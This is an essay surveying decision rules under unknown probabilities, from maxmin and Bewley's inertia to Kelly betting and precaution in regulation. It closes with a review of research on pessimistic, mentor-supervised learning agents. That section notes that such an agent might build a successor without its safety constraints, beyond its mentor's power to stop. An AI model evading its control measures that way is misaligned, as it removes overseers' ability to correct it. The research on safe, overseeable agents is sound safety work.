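Raiffa's argument depends on the independence axiom, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that a preference between two gambles stays the same when both are mixed with a third gamble in the same proportion. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, object that the axiom ignores hedging.

The bent coin illustrates their point. A maxmin agent finds the heads bet and the tails bet equally bad, but if it takes half of each, it gains 0.05 however the coin lands. Mixing each bet half and half with the heads bet leaves the heads bet unchanged, with a worst case of −0.16, but turns the tails bet into the sure gain of 0.05. Independence requires the agent to find these two results equally good, which seems wrong for an agent that dislikes not knowing the odds.

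Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore replace independence with two weaker axioms. Under the first, mixing two acts with a third must preserve the preference between them only if the third is the same in every state of the world, so that it can't act as a hedge. Under the second, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. They keep the ordinary axioms: the agent can rank all acts consistently, small changes in a mixture don't cause jumps in preference, and an act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. They prove that an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some set of probabilities.

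This gives maxmin agents an answer to Raiffa. His two plans are equally good because the coin toss cancels the effect of the unknown proportion of black balls. Someone can accept that and still prefer red to black when there is no coin.

The theorem shows that maxmin is a consistent way to choose, but it assumes aversion to uncertainty without justifying it. It also doesn't help an agent decide which probabilities to include in its range, and the agent's choice can depend entirely on that range. If the agent narrowed its range for the bent coin to between 0.48 and 0.52, the heads bet would have a worst-case expected value of +0.008, and an agent using maxmin would accept it.

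### Keeping the status quo

Bewley instead drops the standard assumption that an agent can compare every pair of options. When some admissible probabilities favour one option and some favour the other, the agent has no preference between them. Its choice would be arbitrary without a further rule, so he adds an assumption he calls inertia, under which the agent stays with the status quo unless an alternative is better under all the admissible probabilities.

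Bewley's rule differs from maxmin if the agent already holds the heads bet and can cancel it for free. A maxmin agent cancels because 0 is better than the bet's worst-case expected value of −0.16. Bewley's agent keeps the bet because cancelling would give up an expected gain of 0.26 if the chance of heads is 0.6.

Bewley thinks this can explain why many kinds of insurance don't exist. Suppose a business has a 5% to 15% chance of losing 100. A maxmin owner would pay up to 15 to insure against the loss. An owner who follows Bewley's rule would pay less than 5, since a higher price would make the insurance a bad deal if the risk is only 5%. An insurer using the same rule and range would want more than 15, so the two would never trade, even though they agree on the range of probabilities.

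Inertia protects an agent with gaps in its preferences from being exploited through a cycle of trades. Without inertia, the agent might swap A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small fee for A, ending up with A again and less money. With inertia, it makes a swap only if the swap is an improvement under every admissible probability, and a series of such improvements can't lead back to the start.

Bewley claims only that inertia is compatible with rationality, not that rationality requires it. He also argues that inertia suits a limited agent. Nobody can write a plan for a whole lifetime, and he argues that powerful computers wouldn't help, because the limit is imagination. An agent that revises its rough plans only for a clear improvement revises them less often and can ignore many new options.

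The rule's weakness is that someone has to decide what the status quo is. A regulator reviewing a drug already on sale could treat either continued sale or the company's last approved safety standard as the status quo, and might reach opposite decisions depending on which it chose. The rule also does not determine Ellsberg's choices, because a person who starts with no bet has no preference between red and black and may choose either.

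### Soares's case against maxmin

In *Knightian uncertainty*, Nate Soares argues that an agent can be as cautious as it should be while still maximising expected utility. It may be cautious because it suspects a trick. As in Bordley's example of the stranger's coin toss, a 10% chance of a trick is enough to make the agent refuse each bet on its own. If it suspects only that the other person knows how the coin landed, it still accepts both bets together, because together they gain 0.10 however the coin landed. A maxmin agent would make the same choices, but this agent needs only ordinary probabilities to make them.

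Another source is risk aversion. Soares imagines paying $1,000,000 for a ticket that returns $2,000,001 if a coin lands heads, with a matching ticket for tails. He would refuse either ticket alone, because losing a million dollars would hurt him far more than winning a million would help, but he would buy both together for a guaranteed $1 profit. Expected utility recommends the same choices once he converts the dollars to utility.

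Risk aversion can't explain Ellsberg's choices, since every bet pays either $100 or nothing. Suspicion can explain them if people think that someone has filled the urn to avoid paying. But the economist William Fellner ran a similar experiment in which people chose their own winning colour, and most still preferred the deck of cards with known proportions. An organiser who doesn't know which colour a person will choose can't stack the deck against it. People may be suspicious out of habit, but in this case the habit is a mistake and doesn't justify their choice.

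Soares's main objection is that a maxmin agent treats nature as an opponent, and only for part of its uncertainty. In his example game, the player must choose drawer A or drawer B without knowing which of two boxes is in front of her.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average +$3) | Win $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average +$5) | Win $10 |

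Suppose the player has no probabilities for the boxes and values money in proportion to the amount. Under maxmin, she compares the drawers' worst-case averages, $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, and picks drawer A, even though she then loses $1,000 in 99 games out of 100. This happens because maxmin uses the worst box for each drawer but still averages over the outcomes inside that box. An expected-utility agent that thinks the boxes equally likely compares averages of $4 and $6 and picks drawer B.

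A defender of maxmin can reply that the example uses dollars, but the rule calls for utility. If losing $1,000 is as bad as it sounds, drawer A has a lower worst case than $3, and maxmin avoids it too. This is right, but it means that the protection against heavy losses comes from the utilities, so maxmin is the wrong tool for avoiding ruin.

Deciding which uncertainty to treat pessimistically is also hard. Suppose a tennis match has finished, and a friend hands the agent a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if Anabel won. The agent could reason that the right credence is now either 0 or 1, and include both in the set of credences it considers. Soares points out that a maxmin agent would then turn down odds of a billion to one on the player of its choice. The agent can avoid this by including only credences that its evidence supports, but then it has to judge what the evidence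 supports, which it already found difficult.

Soares would object that a maxmin agent passes up money it could make. Over 1,000 bent coins, an agent that accepts every bet gains about 50 on average if the coins are as often bent in its favour as against it, while a maxmin agent refuses every bet and gains nothing. However, if the chance of winning is only 0.4 every time, accepting loses about 160. Whether accepting is better depends on whether the agent's errors tend to cancel or all go the same way, which in turn depends on the coins and the people offering the bets. An agent can use evidence to judge this, but a maxmin agent assumes the worst without looking.

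Soares still thinks the rule can be useful to people, because they are overconfident and tend to forget how much a large loss would hurt. He compares it to a rule of thumb such as refusing bets from strangers. (Designers of some learning programs build in similar pessimism on purpose.)

### Is there always a best guess?

Defenders of expected utility often argue that an agent has to act, so it might as well use its best guess at the probability. DiGiovanni, who argued that people should suspend judgment about their effects on the far future, replies that this begs the question. Calling a number the "best guess" assumes that the evidence makes it better than the others. Having to pick an act doesn't imply that an agent has a precise credence that makes that act the right one.

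For the bent coin, 0.5 is arguably the best guess, since nothing the agent knows distinguishes heads from tails. Other cases lack this symmetry. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a dam failing at 2% and an equally good one puts it at 20%. Their average is 11%, but their geometric mean, which is based on ratios, is about 6%. If repairs are worthwhile above 8%, the first average favours repairing the dam and the second does not, and neither expert's evidence shows which average to use.

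DiGiovanni's reply therefore succeeds against the claim that every agent already has a precise best guess, but it doesn't show that a range is less arbitrary than a single number. The agent now has to justify two numbers instead of one, explaining why its range is 2% to 20% and not 1% to 30%. A record of past forecasts could help it choose either a single number or a range, by showing which way of combining the experts has worked and how often the truth fell outside its past ranges. Without a record, giving the range at least shows decision-makers that 11% is not a measured figure.

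### What the rules do to inquiry

The rules also differ on what an agent should learn before it chooses. Suppose the agent can find out the bent coin's exact chance of heads before deciding whether to take the heads bet.

If an expected-utility agent thinks probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally likely and can learn which is correct, it will accept the bet at 0.6, where the bet is worth 0.26, and refuse it at 0.4. This averages 0.13, compared with 0.05 for accepting without knowing, so the agent will pay up to 0.08 to find out. An agent using minimax regret will pay up to 0.16, the largest regret it would otherwise risk.

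A maxmin agent will pay nothing for the information. In its worst case the chance of heads is 0.4, and learning this would only lead it to refuse the bet, as it was going to do anyway. Bewley's agent won't pay either, because it pays only if every admissible probability favours paying, and the fee would be wasted if the chance is 0.4. The agents that worry most about not knowing the odds therefore spend the least to find out, though this isn't true of every decision. If a maxmin agent had to bet on one side or the other, learning the odds first could improve its worst case.

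New information can even widen an agent's range. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and the bent coin out of sight, and the agent can take the heads bet on the *fair* coin. The bet is worth 0.05 whatever the bent coin is like, so all four rules accept it. Now an observer offers to reveal whether the two coins landed the same way. If they did, the chance that the fair coin shows heads is

0.5*p* / [0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)] = *p*,

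which could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. If they landed differently, it is 1 − *p*, which covers the same range. A credence of exactly 0.5 spreads out to a range whichever answer the agent hears. Statisticians call this dilation.

After either answer, a maxmin agent values the bet at −0.16 in the worst case and refuses it. Without an answer, it takes the bet and expects to gain 0.05, so it would pay up to 0.05 to avoid hearing the answer. Good's theorem that free information never hurts an expected-utility agent does not extend to this agent, because its worst case depends on the answer. It assumes that the bent coin's chance of heads is 0.4 if the coins match and 0.6 if they differ, although the same coin cannot have both chances.

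The other rules handle this example better. An agent that maximises expected utility at 0.5, or one that uses minimax regret, accepts the bet after either answer. Bewley's agent keeps the bet if it has already taken it, because giving it up is not better under every probability, but refuses the bet if it hears the answer before taking it.

A maxmin agent loses nothing by listening if it chooses a plan beforehand and keeps to it. The plan "take the bet whatever I hear" is worth 0.05 for every possible bend in the coin, so a maxmin agent would accept it in advance. To keep to the plan, the agent must ignore the choice it would make by applying maxmin again once the answer arrives. It also needs a plan for every piece of news, and a limited agent can't foresee all the news it will get.

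### The dismal theorem

An agent can also average over the probabilities it considers possible. This gives 0.5 again for the bent coin, but it may not give any usable number for large, rare losses. The economist Martin Weitzman proved this in 2009, in work on climate change, and called the result the dismal theorem.

Suppose utility is −1 divided by consumption, a common choice for modelling people who dislike risk. Each time consumption halves, the loss doubles, so the expected loss is finite only if the probability of further halvings falls fast enough. If each extra halving is a quarter as likely as the one before, it contributes half as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite.

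Weitzman's economist doesn't know how widely outcomes are spread, and has to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Even if the logarithm of consumption truly follows a bell curve, this uncertainty gives the forecast a "fat tail", in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls only as a power of their size. With four observations, the probability of *n* halvings falls roughly as 1/*n*⁴, and its contribution to the expected loss is proportional to 2ⁿ/*n*⁴:

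| Halvings | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 2 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 1,326 |

The contributions shrink at first and then grow without limit, so the expected loss is infinite. More observations would raise the power above 4, but doubling eventually overtakes any fixed power. Taken literally, the result implies that people should give up almost everything they have to make the extreme outcomes slightly less likely.

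William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that this requires both a fat tail and a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such a function would spend almost any amount to remove even the smallest chance of ruin, and no society behaves like that. People drive to work, for example, even though it slightly raises their chance of dying.

The table supports him. Ten halvings reduce consumption to about a thousandth of its present level, which in most places would be too little to live on. If the sum stops there, it comes to about 2.8, and the first halving contributes 2 of that. The full sum is infinite only because it includes levels of consumption at which nobody would be alive.

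Extreme risks still matter. Weitzman recognised that a limit on how bad things can get would make the expected loss finite, but he thought the result would depend heavily on the limit. In the example, moving the limit from 20 halvings to 30 multiplies the expected loss by about 150. An economist who sets the limit at starvation still has to decide how much worse human extinction would be. The theorem therefore shows that an analysis can depend almost entirely on a value someone chose for convenience. It doesn't show that the expected loss from climate change is infinite. An agent facing Pascal's mugging has the same problem when the possible loss has no upper limit.

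### When should regulators assume the worst?

Regulators often have to decide about new technologies before anyone can measure the risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes cases where they can give a range for the probability of harm from cases where they can't assign a probability at all.

Upper and lower limits on a probability are sometimes enough to make a decision. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and its chance is between 1% and 5%, so the expected loss is between $100 million and $500 million. A precaution that would prevent it is worth buying at $80 million and not worth buying at $600 million, whatever the probability within that range. The choice of rule matters only for prices between $100 million and $500 million. An agency that uses the midpoint of the range will pay up to $300 million, and one that uses maxmin expected utility will pay up to $500 million.

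When an agent has no probabilities at all, maxmin becomes the older maximin rule, which compares only the worst outcomes. An agency following it would pay up to $10 billion for the same precaution. Economists have objected that this assumes infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein replies that the objection relies on probabilities the agency doesn't have in these cases. He agrees that such cases are rare, because regulators can usually set some limits on the probabilities.

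John Rawls thought maximin was reasonable when three conditions all hold: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and could not accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. Stephen Gardiner has used these conditions to defend a precautionary principle for climate change and genetically modified crops, provided the threat is realistic.

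Sunstein sees a problem with the second condition. If avoiding a catastrophe requires giving up almost nothing, nobody needs a special rule to justify it. In real disputes, the gains that would be lost matter. Strict limits on genetically modified food could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition, and eliminating every worst case from artificial intelligence would also eliminate large benefits to health and safety.

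He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much the agency would lose by guarding against it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody can assign probabilities. An agency following maximin would ban it, which is hard to defend when the possible loss is so small. A ban would make much more sense if the worst case were a pandemic and the benefits were modest. His questions are closer to minimax regret than to maximin, because they compare what the agency could lose by each mistake. Banning the technology could cost $2 billion and allowing it could cost $10 million, so an agency following minimax regret would allow it.

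Maximin becomes more expensive when an agency applies it to many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society facing dozens of possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, along with many serious but lesser hazards, some with a 90% chance of occurring. If the society spends whatever is needed to eliminate the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the rest. Maxmin expected utility has a milder version of this problem. An agency facing twenty dangers like the $10 billion disaster might spend $500 million on each, as though all twenty had a 5% chance. If the true chances average 3%, the precautions cost $4 billion more than the losses they prevent. The true chances are unlikely to all be at the top of their ranges unless one mistake affected every estimate.

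Sunstein ends by accepting that regulators who protect people against a possible catastrophe will sometimes take too many precautions. That is reasonable for a single grave danger when waiting to learn more would be reckless. But it can't be a general policy because, as his own example shows, money spent on one unlikely catastrophe can't be spent on the next.

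## What protects against a catastrophe nobody foresaw?

An agent can't design a specific precaution against a danger nobody has imagined, but it can take measures that limit how much it could lose, whatever the cause. These measures leave it worse off when nothing goes wrong, so it has to decide how much protection to have.

### Waiting before an irreversible act

Suppose a project pays 2 in its first year. After that, it either gains or loses 10, with equal probability, and the agent learns which just before the second year begins.

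If the agent can undo the project, it should start at once. It collects 2, then continues after good news and stops after bad news, so starting is worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. Waiting a year is worth only 5, because the agent does not collect the initial 2.

If the agent can't undo the project, starting now is worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 2. Waiting is still worth 5, since an agent that hasn't started can decline after bad news.

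Starting now is worth 2 and never starting is worth 0, so an analyst who compared only those two choices would recommend starting. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that such a comparison leaves out option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Here the option value is 5, so the first year would have to yield more than 5 to justify starting at once.

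The agent can decide whether to wait without knowing what the bad news would be, as long as it has a rough idea of how likely and how bad the news is, and of whether it will arrive during the wait. If the agent has only a probability *r* of learning the outcome before the second year, waiting is worth 5*r*, so the agent should start now if *r* is below 40%. Waiting is pointless if the danger can be detected only after somebody acts.

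An agent can also pay to make an act reversible. Being able to leave this project for free would raise the agent's best expected result from 5 to 7, so the agent should pay up to 2 for that option. If leaving after bad news costs *c*, starting now is worth 7 − *c*/2, which is better than waiting if *c* is below 4.

### Limiting the stake

An agent that can't wait may still be able to risk less. Suppose it can bet any share of its wealth at even odds in each of ten rounds, and believes it has a 60% chance of winning each one. Staking everything every time maximises its expected wealth, but would leave it only a 0.6% chance of having any money at the end.

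In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the agent stakes a share *f*, a win multiplies its wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. With a chance *p* of winning, the logarithm of its wealth grows on average by

*p* log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

per round. This is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1, or 20% of wealth when *p* is 60%. The table shows the growth per round if the agent stakes 20% or only half as much:

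| True chance of winning | Stake 20% | Stake 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 55% | about 0 | 0.5% |
| 50% | −2.0% | −0.5% |

If the agent is right about its chances, halving the stake reduces growth by a quarter. If the true chance is 55%, the larger stake produces almost no growth, while the smaller one produces about 0.5% a round. If the true chance is 50%, the agent will typically have 13% of its wealth left after 100 rounds with the larger stake and 61% with the smaller one.

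For small stakes, growth is roughly (2*p* − 1)*f* − *f*²/2. The curve is flat near its peak, so staking slightly too little barely reduces growth, but staking twice the best amount eliminates it.

If a risk the agent has never thought of turns one win in twelve into a loss, its estimated 60% chance of winning is really 55%. The agent can protect itself by halving its stake, even without knowing what the risk is.

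Halving the Kelly stake isn't always enough to protect an overconfident agent. When Friedman's NATO officials felt 90% sure, they were right 58% of the time. At even odds, someone with that record who followed Kelly's formula would stake 80% of their wealth and, in the long run, lose about 28% of their wealth per round. Half that stake would still lose about 2% per round. The best stake at a 58% chance is 16%, so an agent with a record of its past confidence should use it to correct its probability before calculating a stake.

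Keeping the stake small protects an agent only if it can't lose more than it staked. Someone who guarantees a friend's debts, for example, may put in no money and still lose their house.

### Good surprises

A limited stake also lets an agent profit from situations it can't analyse. *Investing in the Unknown and Unknowable* (Zeckhauser, 2010) describes how the economist David Ricardo bought British government bonds four days before the Battle of Waterloo. Ricardo couldn't calculate the odds, but he had few competitors and an eager seller, and he stood to gain much more if Napoleon lost than he would lose if Napoleon won.

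Zeckhauser observes that many millionaires have made investments that grew tenfold. An investment that is equally likely to grow tenfold or shrink to a tenth is very attractive on average, but its appeal depends on how much of her wealth the investor stakes. If she puts in everything each time, one win and one loss leave her where she started. If she puts in half each time, a win multiplies her wealth by 5.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.55, so one of each roughly triples it.

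Zeckhauser concedes that gains and losses need not be symmetric in this way. The millionaires are also weak evidence about the odds, because people who lost nine-tenths of their money didn't become millionaires.

### Reserves and safety margins

A firm with six months' costs in the bank can survive a six-month interruption whether the cause is a fire, a strike or something nobody has thought of, whereas fire insurance pays only after a fire.

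Holding a reserve costs the firm the extra return the money could have earned elsewhere. If the firm holds €1 million at 2% interest when it could earn 8% by expanding, the reserve costs €60,000 a year. If the reserve would prevent a bankruptcy costing €3 million, it is worth holding when the chance of needing it is above 2% a year. The firm can estimate that chance from how often interruptions of any kind have hit similar firms.

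A safety margin can protect a structure against dangers nobody foresaw. An engineer who expects loads of up to 40 tonnes may build a bridge to carry 80. The extra strength covers heavier lorries, poor steel and rust, even rust from a cause nobody knows about. It may do nothing against a flood that washes away the foundations, because a margin protects only against dangers that affect the quantity the engineer allowed for.

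Zeckhauser warns investors against excessive safety margins. If none of their bridges ever falls down in an unknowable world, he writes, they are "building them too strong". This makes financial sense when there are many bridges. If strengthening one costs €1 million and a collapse costs €50 million, strengthening pays only when it lowers the chance of collapse by more than two percentage points. Someone who applies this rule to a thousand bridges should expect a few collapses. But the rule works only if the builder can survive each loss. It doesn't apply to a loss that would end everything, because no later gains could make up for it.

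### Small trials and diversification

The colonial governor whose bounty led people to breed cobras lost 5. If he had tried the bounty in a tenth of the colony, he would have lost about 0.5 and learned the same thing. This would have worked even if he hadn't suspected that anyone would breed snakes, as long as the trial lasted long enough for people to start.

Larger trials are more likely to reveal rare faults. If a fault shows up in one use in 100, a trial of 300 uses has a 95% chance of revealing it. If it shows up in one use in 10,000, the same trial has only a 3% chance. A small trial can also miss dangers that appear only at full scale, such as a shortage that begins when everybody adopts the same product.

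Diversification limits the damage from any one surprise. Suppose an investor can put all her money into one firm or divide it equally among ten, and each firm has a 5% chance of a fraud that would wipe out her investment in it. With one firm, she has a 5% chance of losing everything. With ten firms whose frauds are independent, that chance is negligible, but she has a 40% chance of losing at least a tenth of her money. Her expected loss is 5% either way.

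This works only if the firms are independent. If all ten use the same auditor, and there is a 1% chance that he is helping all of them to hide losses, her chance of losing everything is at least 1%, however many of his clients she adds. She can't list every common cause, but she can look for what the firms share, such as a supplier or a location, without knowing how it might fail.

### Deciding where to look

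An agent can't set aside reserves and run trials for every decision, so it needs a quick way to tell which decisions deserve them. In *Grappling with Ignorance*, Roy and Zeckhauser (2015) consider decisions where people can't list the important outcomes. They use the term "consequential amazing development" for an outcome that is better or worse than the extreme events of a typical month and that the person had not contemplated. What counts as one can vary from person to person. A challenge to a duel would count today, but not in seventeenth-century France, where people could easily imagine one even though it was unusual.

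They distinguish three kinds of unforeseen development. People could have thought of "conventional" ones with some effort, but miss "blindered" ones because of strong emotions or wishful thinking. No amount of effort would have revealed "deep" ones. More thought can therefore help with the first two kinds, but only measures that don't depend on foresight, such as reserves, can help with deep ones.

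Roy and Zeckhauser recommend quickly scanning each decision for possible major surprises. If the estimated chance of such surprises multiplied by their likely size is substantial, the agent should think harder and then change its plans to make them rarer or less harmful. A quick scan is enough when choosing between chicken and lasagna, but putting one's savings into a partner's business probably requires more thought.

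The scan requires an estimate of how often surprises happen, which Roy and Zeckhauser admit is extremely difficult to make because such events are rare and usually unique. They also can't test their advice in a laboratory, since warning people that something unimaginable will happen would spoil the experiment. Instead, they study characters in literature. These stories can show how people overlook things, but not how often surprises happen, because writers choose their plots.

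They also cite an estimate that each dollar of US federal grants for reducing disaster damage produces four dollars of benefits. The estimate is encouraging for preparation in general, but it doesn't show how well preparation works against a disaster nobody has imagined.

### When precautions do harm

A precaution can create new dangers. Suppose a hospital has a 2% chance each year of a long power cut, and a backup generator works 90% of the time. The generator reduces the chance of losing power to 0.2%, but its fuel adds a 0.5% chance of an equally harmful fire, so the total risk falls from 2% to about 0.7%. A second generator would reduce the chance of losing power to 0.02% but raise the chance of a fire to about 1%, making the hospital less safe than with one.

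People may also respond to protection by taking more risks. If a flood wall reduces a town's chance of flooding from 2% to 0.5% a year, but the number of houses behind it then grows fivefold, the expected damage rises by a quarter.

Delay is harmful when it withholds something valuable. Suppose a regulator is reviewing a new drug that would save 1,000 lives a year if it is sound, but has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would cause 10,000 more deaths than the drug prevents before anybody noticed. Another year of study would expose the fault. On average, waiting that year would avoid 500 deaths but fail to save 950 people. The regulator should wait only if the chance of such a fault is above about 9%.

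Regulators may still prefer to wait, because the victims of a bad drug are easier to identify than the people a good one would have saved. Zeckhauser notes that investors often avoid unknowable situations to protect themselves from criticism. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a government postpones protecting a rare species until it has better evidence, the species may die out first.

### A learning agent that assumes the worst

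Some computer scientists have built these ideas into programs that learn by reinforcement. Such a program learns to collect as much "reward" as it can, where reward is a number that measures how well it is doing. It usually learns by trying many actions, which is dangerous if one of them could cause irreparable harm. Its designers can forbid only the disasters they have imagined and are able to define.

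Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that is reluctant to cause anything unprecedented, good or bad. It has a mentor, such as a human operator, who can choose an action for it. It also has an enormous list of world-models, which are hypotheses about how actions lead to observations and rewards, and it updates its credences in them by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

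1. It takes the most probable world-models until together they cover a fixed share *β* of its credence, such as 99%.
2. It finds the plan whose worst expected reward across those models is highest. This is maxmin expected utility, with the models as the admissible probabilities.
3. It estimates how well the mentor would do, using a world-model and a model of the mentor drawn at random according to its credences. If the mentor would do better by more than a random margin, or if its own plan has a worst case of zero, it lets the mentor act.

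This prevents events that have never happened before, such as the opening of a certain valve. The list includes a model that matches the true world until the valve opens and then predicts zero reward forever. While the valve stays shut, this model fits the evidence as well as the true one, so the ratio between the agent's credences in them never changes. If *β* is high enough, the agent always considers this model. Any plan that opens the valve immediately then has a worst case of zero, so the agent picks another plan or lets the mentor act.

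Suppose the agent's credence in the true model is 50% and its credence in the gloomy one is a thousandth of that. Any *β* above 99.95% then includes the gloomy model. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever causing the event before the mentor does is at most

(1 − *β*)/(*cw*),

where *w* is its initial credence in the true model and *c* is the gloomy model's share of that credence. If *w* is 1% and *c* is one in a thousand, the agent needs a *β* of 99.99999% to bring this bound down to 1%.

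The designers need a limit on how much computation it would take to recognise the catastrophe, but they don't need to describe it. The limit lets them include models complex enough to predict zero reward afterwards. The list of models must also contain the true world, and the list of the investor who had never imagined a certain kind of fraud did not. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids his mistake by considering far more hypotheses than any real agent could, which makes the method intractable.

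Their agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. It can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, and one earns twice as much reward, the agent learns to prefer that one. The theorem doesn't limit how long any of this takes.

In an AI Alignment Forum post introducing the paper, Cohen (posting as michaelcohen, 2020) says he doesn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to be safe, and that it might never do much better than a human. In a reply, the AI researcher Rohin Shah adds that such an agent might always hand over to the mentor, which would make it useless.

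### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a simpler design that maximises ordinary expected reward instead of using maxmin. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its models allow rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is a large number. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it can gain little from a novel scheme, while its models still allow for a very large loss.

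The mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below. If *L* is 999, a 0.2% credence that every future reward will be −999 is enough to trigger this. The agent also hands over control at random times to learn from the mentor, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if *L* is large enough, the agent's own choices never cause a given simple event before a mentor has caused it. An event is simple if a short program can recognise it. Each extra bit in that program doubles the *L* that the proof requires, so ten extra bits require an *L* about 1,000 times larger. They also prove a limit on how fast the agent's losses relative to its best mentor can accumulate, which the 2020 paper does not.

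No computer can run the agent exactly, and nobody has yet tested how much performance an approximation would sacrifice for safety. The agent also avoids new things that are harmless, including achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### How often must an agent ask for help?

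A mentor's time is limited, so a useful agent must need less help as it learns. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a series of situations and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent never observes these chances, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

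In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent can't use an answer about one section to find the safe action in another.

Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it will choose wrongly about 450,000 times. In a typical version of the construction, each wrong choice has on average a one-in-40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the agent's chance of avoiding one over the million steps is about one in 77,000.

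Plaut and his co-authors derive such a small chance of catastrophe from each wrong choice by assuming that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, which they call local generalisation. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also suits a 3.1 mm spot. This assumption isn't enough by itself, so they get a better result by also assuming that the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn.

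The algorithm learns to imitate the mentor, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks for help when the situation differs too much from those in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering, which limits the danger of each mistake. As the planned number of steps grows, the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero, and so does the extra risk of catastrophe from using the agent instead of the mentor. This doesn't mean the total risk falls during a run. An agent with a longer run ahead needs a stricter standard for what counts as familiar.

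*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions have permanent effects. Without help, such an agent may face the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. With a mentor and similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches or exceeds the mentor's, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

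The share can shrink very slowly. Ignoring constant factors, their limit on questions in a million steps is about 32,000 if one number describes each situation, and more than 500,000 if ten numbers do. The agent also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and the problem of reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is still unsolved.

### The mentor

All these results compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole run, an agent that does nearly as well may have a risk of about 5% too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that perhaps nobody should give a machine a task if no almost-always-safe mentor exists for it.

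The mentor only has to choose safe actions when it is in control, which is easier than recognising every dangerous plan the agent might come up with. A person can avoid poisoning a river without knowing every chemical that would do it. But the agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations, where a human's experience may also be least useful. A mentor who has to act quickly during a new kind of accident can be as unaware of the danger as the agent is. Consulting several mentors would help only if they didn't share a blind spot.

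In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study what an agent can do without a mentor. Their agent can follow a policy that works in familiar situations, or abstain, which always earns zero. Its losses from acting can be arbitrarily large, but they can't grow too quickly as situations become less familiar.

An agent that always acts on its first step, however strange the situation, can provably have an infinite expected loss. One algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar cases, and stops acting in parts of that region where the evidence shows that acting does harm. If the situations keep coming from the same source, the algorithm's average loss compared with the best possible choices approaches zero. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee this, because the agent can't find out whether acting is worthwhile without risking a huge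 loss.

The method relies on the agent having a safe way to do nothing. An agent that sorts applications can leave a strange one for later, but a self-driving car in the fast lane of a motorway can't safely stop.
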